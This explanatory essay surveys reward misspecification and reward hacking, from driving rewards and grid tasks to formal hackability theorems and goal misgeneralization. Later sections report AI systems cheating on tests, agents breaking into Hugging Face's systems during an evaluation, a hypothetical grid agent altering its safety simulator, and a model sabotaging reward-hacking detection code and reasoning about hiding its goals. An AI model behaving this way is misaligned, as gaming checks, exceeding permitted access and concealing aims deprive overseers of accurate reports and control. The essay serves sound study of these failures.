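Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents, ten of them in detail. They developed eight checks for finding errors in a reward. One checks whether the reward ranks staying parked above crashing halfway to the destination, as anyone would. They could calculate both returns for nine papers, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return.

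When a reward is given for progress, crashing can easily score higher than staying parked. If a car receives +1 for each metre it drives and −100 for a crash, it scores 400 by crashing after 500 metres and 0 by staying parked.

Another check uses the standard gamble. It finds the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p G(arrival) + (1 − p) G(crash).

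Suppose the reward is 0 for staying parked, 100 for arriving and −50 for crashing. The agent then prefers driving to staying parked as long as it crashes on fewer than two trips in three. If trips are 10 kilometres long and the designer will accept one crash per million kilometres, the reward for crashing has to be about −10 million, which is 100,000 times the size of the reward for arriving.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing game, but neither point explains so large a gap.

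A success-or-failure reward can have the same flaw. If the reward is 1 for arriving safely and 0 for everything else, staying parked and crashing both get 0, so the agent should set out even if its chance of arriving safely is only 1 per cent. The designer can correct this by randomly labelling a decision to stay parked as a success, with probability 0.99999.

A heavy penalty for crashes, like a heavy penalty for wrong answers, can teach an unskilled agent not to try at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the agent improves.

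Comparing drives and gambles in this way requires no training, but it does not find every error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that nobody can check every traffic situation by hand to find those where a reward encourages bad driving. As a first step, it proposes programs that generate critical situations automatically.

### Rewards designed by trial and error

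Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues then gave a small task to 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 on each step. The goal is to be fed on as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They also chose a learning algorithm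 and its settings.

When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the submitted rewards made the right behaviour optimal. Only 47 per cent did so when the food and water were in opposite corners, so 53 per cent of participants had written a reward that failed in at least one layout.

One participant chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. If the food is nine steps away, a successful trip gains about 0.7 per step over staying at the water for roughly ten steps, or 7 in all, before thirst returns. The agent must then walk back hungry and thirsty, which loses 1.3 per step by the same comparison, or about 12 in all.

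The participant had ranked the four states by how good they were to be in, and 83 per cent of participants reasoned this way. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Ranking states like this confuses reward with value. Not being thirsty is useful because it allows the agent to eat, and a value function would reflect that. But because the 0.3 is a reward, the agent collects it again on every step it spends at the water.

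Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning method. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with different settings. With one reward, the agent spent between 87,000 and 102,000 training steps fed when its discount factor was 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99.

The participants' work showed signs of the same problem. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is generous, since an advantage of four fed steps per attempt with a single algorithm was enough.

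The original measure, a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent was fed, would have avoided these errors. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants added other rewards.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

A verifier's test for success can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check whether a model has solved each one. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions.

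At least 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, have unsound tests. The 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI had chosen problems with many failures.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes faulty tests more harmful. If a test requires a detail that the problem description omits, a model can pass by remembering the original solution but not by solving the problem independently. Rewarding models for passing such a test would favour memory over problem-solving.

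Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but each test can also reject correct ones. If each of 20 tests independently rejects 1 per cent of correct programs, about 18 per cent of correct programs fail at least one. People therefore also need to check whether the programs a stronger verifier rejects are really wrong.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another remedy is to assume that designers make mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of Alice, who sets a robot's rewards through a program that recognises types of terrain. When the robot first encounters lava, the program produces a meaningless classification, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive into the lava.

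Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she wrote a reward that led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, and it applies Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

Suppose the practice area had grass but no lava. If Alice disliked driving on grass much more than her reward implied, she would have seen the robot cross lawns and corrected the reward. Her reward is therefore good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava, since any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in the practice area.

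The robot then has to rely on its prior beliefs about lava. If it assigns a 10 per cent chance to a penalty of 1,000 and a 90 per cent chance to no penalty, the average penalty is 100. It should therefore take any detour around the lava that reduces its reward by less than 100. If it used only the written reward, it might act as if lava carried no penalty.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because many participants' rewards worked only in some layouts. But 17 per cent of the rewards failed even in the easier layouts, which casts doubt on one of the approach's assumptions. The approach also needs a prior that includes whatever Alice cares about, and a robot that treats everything unfamiliar as possible lava may accomplish little.

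### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

A misspecified reward does harm only if the agent finds behaviour that exploits the error. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this can happen at all. They call the reward that the agent optimises the proxy and compare it with the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

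J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, a change of policy can raise the proxy return and lower the true one.

In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean. The table lists the rewards for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Choice that the proxy gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
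| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | prefers the attic to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | prefers the attic and bedroom together to the kitchen |

The proxy in the first row ignores the kitchen but never reverses the true order of policies unless the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, while another cleans the kitchen every day. The first has the higher proxy return (0.5 versus 0) but the lower true return (0.5 versus 1).

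Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by its visit counts. If the two rewards rank policies differently, neither is constant, and the agent can shift its visit counts slightly in any direction, some small shift raises one value and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this, because small shifts are still possible.

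According to an earlier theorem, every reward over a finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. This condition is necessary because, with only two policies, a proxy can only rank them in the same order as the reward, rank them in the opposite order or treat them as equal. The theorem is of little help to a designer, because it guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that the designer's own proxy is safe.

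Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when treated as a proxy for people's broader values. They concede that their definition of hackability may be too strict. A pair of policies can make a reward hackable even if training would never lead from one to the other, and the definition ignores how much true reward the agent would lose. Some hackable rewards may therefore be safe in practice.

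*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition of reward hacking, from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable only if optimising it gives a worse true result than that policy does. The paper proves that its method of correcting a reward with feedback prevents this. The guarantee is useful if the reference policy is already acceptable, but the agent could still miss most of the possible improvement.

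An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings can make the same kind of error even with a perfect reward. If the delivery robot's model wrongly represents the shortcut as reliable, the robot will prefer it to a safer route. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that such reversals of preference are almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large. But if small losses are ignored, the agent is safe from them within some planning horizon.

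### How much information does a safe reward need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a misspecified reward becomes more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable. In its example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages rare and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. An incompetent agent could not get these changes accepted.

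In their model, the designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for each possible outcome and must write a proxy before knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then finds the best policy for the proxy in the real environment. Marklund and colleagues compare the true reward it achieves with two baselines:

- the contemporary value, V₀, is the best average result of a policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward, such as an untrained robot that falls over;
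- the primordial value, V̄, is the best average result of a capable agent that optimises a reward unrelated to the true one.

They assume that V̄ is close to zero and V₀ much higher. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. Their first theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward to avoid this:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

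Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent can bring about any one outcome, and σ̄ measures how much the true reward varies when an agent optimises an unrelated objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses with these success probabilities.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and only one group turns out to be attainable. The agent will choose whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward. The proxy is therefore safe only if the highest-reward outcome in nearly every group is a good one.

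If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not much for a modern reward model. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive amount by supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach a terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The danger therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

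The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal rewards but still assumes independence between groups. People's preferences are more regular than either version assumes, since someone who wants to avoid a blackout in one city probably wants to avoid one in another.

A third theorem concerns agents with limited capabilities. It considers an agent that chooses policies with probabilities P to maximise

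λ × expected proxy reward − KL(P, P₀),

where P₀ is an uninformed starting point and λ is the optimisation pressure. However little information the proxy may contain, there is a proxy and a value of λ with which the agent does better than V₀, provided that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem does not tell the designer how to find them.

### Cheating on tests

Cheating also makes an agent's abilities hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR said the figures were not robust.

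Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success and 57 per cent if the evaluator excludes the tasks it cheated on. Whether the model passes a 50 per cent mark depends on the scoring rule.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

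Reward hacking can also go unnoticed during training. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Skalse and colleagues describe other cases where the true reward first rose with the proxy reward and then suddenly collapsed, so good results early in training do not show that a proxy is safe. The obvious precaution is to measure success with a separate test that does not affect the reward.

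### Comparisons, constraints and continued feedback

Instead of writing a reward, a designer can learn one from people's choices between two attempts. A common model of these choices is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

and the program fits r to the recorded choices. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, for example, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Most people find it easier to make such choices than to put a price on a crash.

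The learned reward is still a proxy. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead got a high learned reward by putting itself between the object and the camera. They recommend using such rewards only to train a policy under controlled conditions, and then testing the policy before anyone relies on it.

The information bound also applies to learned rewards. One choice between two attempts gives at most one bit, so learning 4 million bits would take at least 4 million choices. A reward model that starts with a language model's knowledge of what people value may need far fewer.

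Explicit constraints can forbid specific actions, such as changing the grid's simulator, and can express limits on averages that no single reward can. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually rule out a particular failure once somebody has identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Each constraint also needs its own verifier, and an agent may find a way around that too.

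Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward while the agent works, so that the agent can ask about unfamiliar outcomes and people can correct it. This removes the need to foresee everything, but it works only if people notice mistakes in time. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such feedback would prevent a catastrophe.

### When the agent learns a different goal

All these remedies try to improve the reward or limit how far the agent pursues it. They are not enough if a correct reward fits two different goals during training. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game called CoinRun. An agent had to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level.

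The researchers then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents could still avoid the obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned exactly the same reward, so nobody could have told from the returns, or with a better verifier, which of the two an agent had learned to do.

Varying the coin's position in some training levels made the error much less common. This works when the designer knows what to vary. The coincidence in CoinRun is obvious once somebody points it out, but a complex task may contain thousands that nobody has noticed.

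In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues more generally that an agent's aims do not follow directly from the reward, and that trained agents will not by default try to maximise it. In many training methods, the reward affects the agent only through the size and direction of each update. Rewarding an action strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. If those processes did not represent the reward, the update does not necessarily make the agent seek it.

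Other researchers disagree about what training will favour. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that people sometimes reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, so a model that works out what earns reward will do better in training than one that follows its designers' intentions. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to take control of the process that produces its reward, if several assumptions about how it learns and plans hold.

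The CoinRun experiment supports Turner's basic point, since the agents pursued neither the coin nor the reward once both had been moved. It does not refute Cotra's argument, which concerns systems that understand their own training. Turner's argument is also weaker for an agent that compares plans by explicitly predicting their rewards, because that agent uses reward to decide what to do.

### From cheating to broader misbehaviour

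*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a language model learns when training rewards cheating. The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program so that the test software recorded a pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed this kind of cheating.

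The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time began to misbehave in tests unrelated to earning reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its answers. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks by itself.

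The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and made cheating easy to find, so the percentages show what can happen after reward hacking, not how often it happens in ordinary training.

The same reward led to different behaviour depending on how the instructions described the task. In some runs, the researchers added a line to the prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of tasks, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to behave like an untrustworthy agent in general, whereas a model that cheats with permission does not.

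Written instructions can also express an objective more fully than a sensor can. A reader of "Deliver the parcel undamaged" can use their knowledge of parcels and damage, while a pressure sensor measures only pressure. But training a model to follow the instruction requires some way to judge whether it did. If the judge is another model, it can make mistakes that the trained model can learn to exploit. The permission to cheat also did not reduce the cheating itself.

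### Does a bad reward show that no good one exists?

Defenders of reward-based learning, including DeepMind (2020), attribute these failures to misspecified tasks, not to flaws in the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues even consider the term "reward hacking" unfair to the agent, since the agent correctly optimises the reward it was given.

The reply is logically sound because, as Skalse and Abate note, for any single deterministic policy there is some reward that makes it optimal. The examples also support the reply. A driving reward can penalize crashes more heavily, and in the food-and-water task a simple, correct reward was available from the start, but nearly all the participants changed it.

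But a designer still has to find the right reward. In the food-and-water task, the researchers knew the true measure of success, so they could identify the errors. For driving, Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a reward matches the interests of passengers, pedestrians and everyone else affected.

The reply also does not cover goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, the reward for collecting the coin was already correct, but the agents needed more varied levels to learn the right goal from it.
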